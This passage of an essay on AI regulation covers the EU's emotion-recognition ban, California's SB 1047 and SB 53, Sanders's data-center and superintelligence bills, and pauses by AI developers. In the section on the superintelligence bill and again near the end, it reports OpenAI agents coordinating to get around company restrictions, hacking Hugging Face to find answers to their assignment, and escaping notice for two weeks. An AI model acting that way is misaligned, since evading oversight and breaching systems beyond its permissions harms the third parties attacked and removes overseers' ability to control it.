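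The case for regulating emotion-recognition software changes when critics don't assume that it works. Senator Jeff Merkley feared that it worked too well, which suggests limits on government surveillance. Others think it doesn't work, which suggests keeping it away from anyone who would act on its results. Sharma describes how Europe moved toward the second position. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly required companies using the software to tell people about it. Campaigners objected that this would make a product with little scientific basis seem respectable. The software relies on the theory that each emotion has the same outward signs in everybody, but psychologists have found that they vary between people and cultures.

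The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Lawmakers allowed medical and safety uses and, according to Sharma, exempted the detection and investigation of crime. A rule based on Merkley's fear might have been nearly the reverse. The premise that the software cannot read emotions doesn't explain the exemption for the police, because it applies to suspects as much as to job applicants. Sharma attributes the gaps in the law to political compromise.

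An argument that a product doesn't work no longer applies if the product improves. Software that judged moods correctly would still let a manager punish someone for looking bored. Campaigners who want a ban on such software to remain in place as it improves also need to argue about what employers have a right to know.

The United States has no comparable federal rule. Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "bunk science" in 2023 and backed the European ban, but Sharma found only one substantive discussion of it in Congress after January 2020. Federal guidance on hiring software, like the audits that Raji and colleagues criticize, covered bias but not whether the tools worked.

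### Rules for models nobody had built

California's Senate Bill 1047 rested on the power claim. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut it down. The state could have sued developers who caused such harm by neglecting these duties. According to a 2024 legislative document that Bareis quotes, the aim was to prevent catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." The journalist Brian Merchant thought the bill's priorities were skewed because he doubted that the real threat from AI was a chemical weapon.

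When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected, much as Merchant had, that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The largest developers also opposed the bill, so in this case a present-harm critic's reasoning served their interests. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

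The phrase about models "not yet known to exist" sounds less absurd now. SB 1047's list of catastrophes included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. This shows that the drafters had identified a real kind of danger, but not that the bill would have prevented anything, since Anthropic acted without a law.

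Ursula von der Leyen also made a claim about future models when she forecast, at a conference on the EU budget, that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. The scientists who objected asked her to withdraw the forecast, arguing that it came from company marketing rather than evidence. The forecast has held up well, but they had a good point about procedure, because a forecast made at a budget conference is a reason to spend money. "Approach human reasoning" has no agreed test, so nobody could have checked her claim then, and people can still argue about whether it has come true. If she had named a benchmark and a score, the scientists could have disputed the evidence for her forecast.

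### Executives' forecasts as findings of Congress

Sanders went further than von der Leyen by putting executives' forecasts into a bill. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the building of new AI data centers. Nine of the ten warnings about AI that open the bill are statements or plans of company founders and executives, and the tenth comes from Geoffrey Hinton. The nine include Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, Bill Gates's prediction that people won't be needed "for most things," and Mustafa Suleyman's forecast about white-collar work. The list includes no economists or employment statistics. The warnings follow the words "Congress finds that," so passing the bill would make Amodei's guess about entry-level jobs an official finding of Congress.

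This time, Sanders kept some of the conditions that AI developers had attached to their statements. The bill quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries do the same, and Demis Hassabis as supporting a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too.

The demands are more ordinary than the findings, and a town worried about its water supply could support most of them without believing Musk's claims. Data center construction could resume once Congress passed laws requiring federal safety approval of AI products, protecting workers from displacement and sharing the industry's wealth. New data centers would not be allowed to raise people's electricity bills or harm the environment, and would need the consent of nearby communities.

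The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, relies more on events. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The announcement also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and critics can hold the companies to those promises without believing their forecasts.

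Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban AI systems that "surpass human intelligence," but their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. Companies already advertise products that match people at many tasks, so the bill's reach could depend on whether those claims are accepted. The ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

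The bill would also prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, according to the sponsors' press release, today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. The release also says they can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the traits. If these claims are taken literally, the bill would make it a crime to possess models already on sale. Reason, a libertarian magazine, considers this a flaw. Sanders and Casar may not mind, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But courts sometimes consult sponsors' statements when interpreting a law, so a legislator who exaggerates what today's models can do might widen what the law forbids.

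Opponents of the bill also assume that AI will be very capable. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. Several employees of AI companies took the sponsors' side. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and he thought it might attract some Republicans.

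### Would rivals build it anyway?

The most common objection to a pause is that someone else will keep developing AI. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that a moratorium makes no sense because China is not slowing down. Leach sees a contradiction in companies telling the Senate both that nobody can stop AI and that a heavy-handed law might stifle it. Both claims can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to drive out of one country. In that case, whether AI is inevitable depends on whether countries can cooperate, which they have sometimes done.

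In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies widely used them. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The American supersonic airliner project ended because Congress cut its funding in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land.

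Other attempts failed or only caused delays. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous program to develop them. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years.

Bans have worked best when few people could make the thing, inspectors could see them doing it, or hardly anyone wanted it, as with blinding lasers. Dally was right that nobody can recall published algorithms, and the same is true of downloaded models. But training a new leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips from a few suppliers and buildings that use as much power as a city, and governments could find those. Demand is the harder problem, because more than a billion people use AI.

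Governments can redirect AI more easily than they can stop it. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that, from December 2, the EU prohibits apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, along with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The argument that regulation lets rival countries get ahead is weak here, since governments don't worry about falling behind in making such apps. The ban is only days old, so nobody knows how well it will work.

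On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. So a leading company can choose to slow down while its rivals are close behind. But the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

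A simplified race shows how a long delay can have such a small effect. A capability arrives when the first company reaches it. If the leader waits d days and its nearest rival is g days behind, the arrival moves back by

postponement = the smaller of d and g

A company that waits postpones a capability by no more than its lead over its rivals, so a company three days ahead that waits 42 days postpones it by three days. This calculation leaves out that Anthropic's smaller experiments continued during the delay, that rivals who copy the leader may slow down when it does, and that others may speed up to take advantage.

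The same rule applies to groups. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer stopped at once, they could therefore postpone a capability by up to six to 12 months. An agreement that included China could postpone it for as long as both sides kept to it. People who say only an international agreement could change the outcome are right about long delays, but a national pause might still delay a capability by a useful amount.

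The two-to-three-day estimate also measures something other than Anthropic's main goal. Amodei said the company wanted to protect its model files from theft and improve the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Six weeks can help with both even if every rival keeps going.

Several people now propose making others stop too. Sanders and Casar would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and the data center bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day the two unveiled the superintelligence ban. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants in legislation, including outside evaluators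 with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A promise to slow down if everyone else does may be sincere, but it requires no action until somebody organizes the others.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates harmful algorithms, rejects the claim that AGI is inevitable. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that debates about AGI turn a speculative possibility into a fixed assumption, so governments ask how to align superintelligence with human values without asking whether they want it. The group thinks policy should treat the arrival of AGI as an outcome that governments can promote or avoid.

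That criticism fits Altman, whom the paper quotes as confident that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, but it fits many safety advocates poorly. The paper cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in Time as a pessimistic form of determinism, but Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide shutdown, which would be pointless if he thought AI unstoppable. Sanders accepts far more of the developers' forecasts than AlgorithmWatch does, yet his bill treats superintelligence much as the group recommends, as something a legislature can refuse.

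### Diversion or preparation

Critics who focus on present harms say that sharing developers' assumptions about what AI can do distracts lawmakers from damage AI is already doing and favors large companies. Safety advocates can answer that sharing them prepared governments for abilities that did arrive. The outcomes of some of the main proposals give a little evidence about both claims.

| Measure | Premise | Status in December 2026 |
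|---|---|---|
| EU ban on emotion recognition at work and school | The product does not work | In force since February 2025 |
| Take It Down Act (US), against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | The product works and people abuse it | Law since May 2025 |
| EU ban on nudification apps | The product works and people abuse it | In force since December 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Future models could cause catastrophes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
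| California's SB 53 | Future models could cause catastrophes | Law since September 2025 |
| Data center moratorium | AI will replace most workers and may escape control | Introduced in March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI may soon overpower people | Introduced in September 2026 |

Of these seven, all the rules about present harms passed, but only the mildest of the rules about catastrophe did. Two of the six hearings in Leach's study were about journalism and election deepfakes, and the state legislators in Schiff and Schiff's email experiment were interested in social harms too. This evidence does not suggest that fear of superintelligence has crowded out other concerns.

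The table leaves out one serious setback for present-harm critics, however. The EU amendment that added the nudification ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had complained about compliance costs, and the technical standards were late. Nobody has shown that talk of superintelligence contributed to the delay.

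Whether the shared assumptions favor large companies depends on the rule. Under a moratorium on data center construction, companies that own data centers would keep them and newcomers could not build any. Federal approval before release would take a bigger share of a startup's budget than of Google's. SB 1047, by contrast, put its burdens on companies that could spend $100 million on a model, and the largest ones fought it. Rules about particular uses can also suit large companies. At the first Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of how people use AI rather than of the technology itself. Such a rule might put most of the duties on the hospital or bank that buys a model and few on the company that built it.

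There is little evidence that these shared assumptions prepared the United States. Congress has done little to restrain the industry, as Fortune noted in September, and Hawley's testing program is still only a proposal. Britain did more, founding what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit on the dangers of the most advanced models. Many critics then called the summit a distraction from present harms. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the institute had already estimated how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing, so the government did not have to rely on the company's account.

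The EU also acted on such warnings. Bengio helped lead the drafting of a code of practice that asks makers of the most capable models to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Bareis counts his appointment as a sign of hype turning into policy, but after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, it looks more like ordinary caution. The code is voluntary, though the AI Act makes the underlying duties binding. The British institute can test a model and publish what it finds, but ministers gave it no power to block a release.
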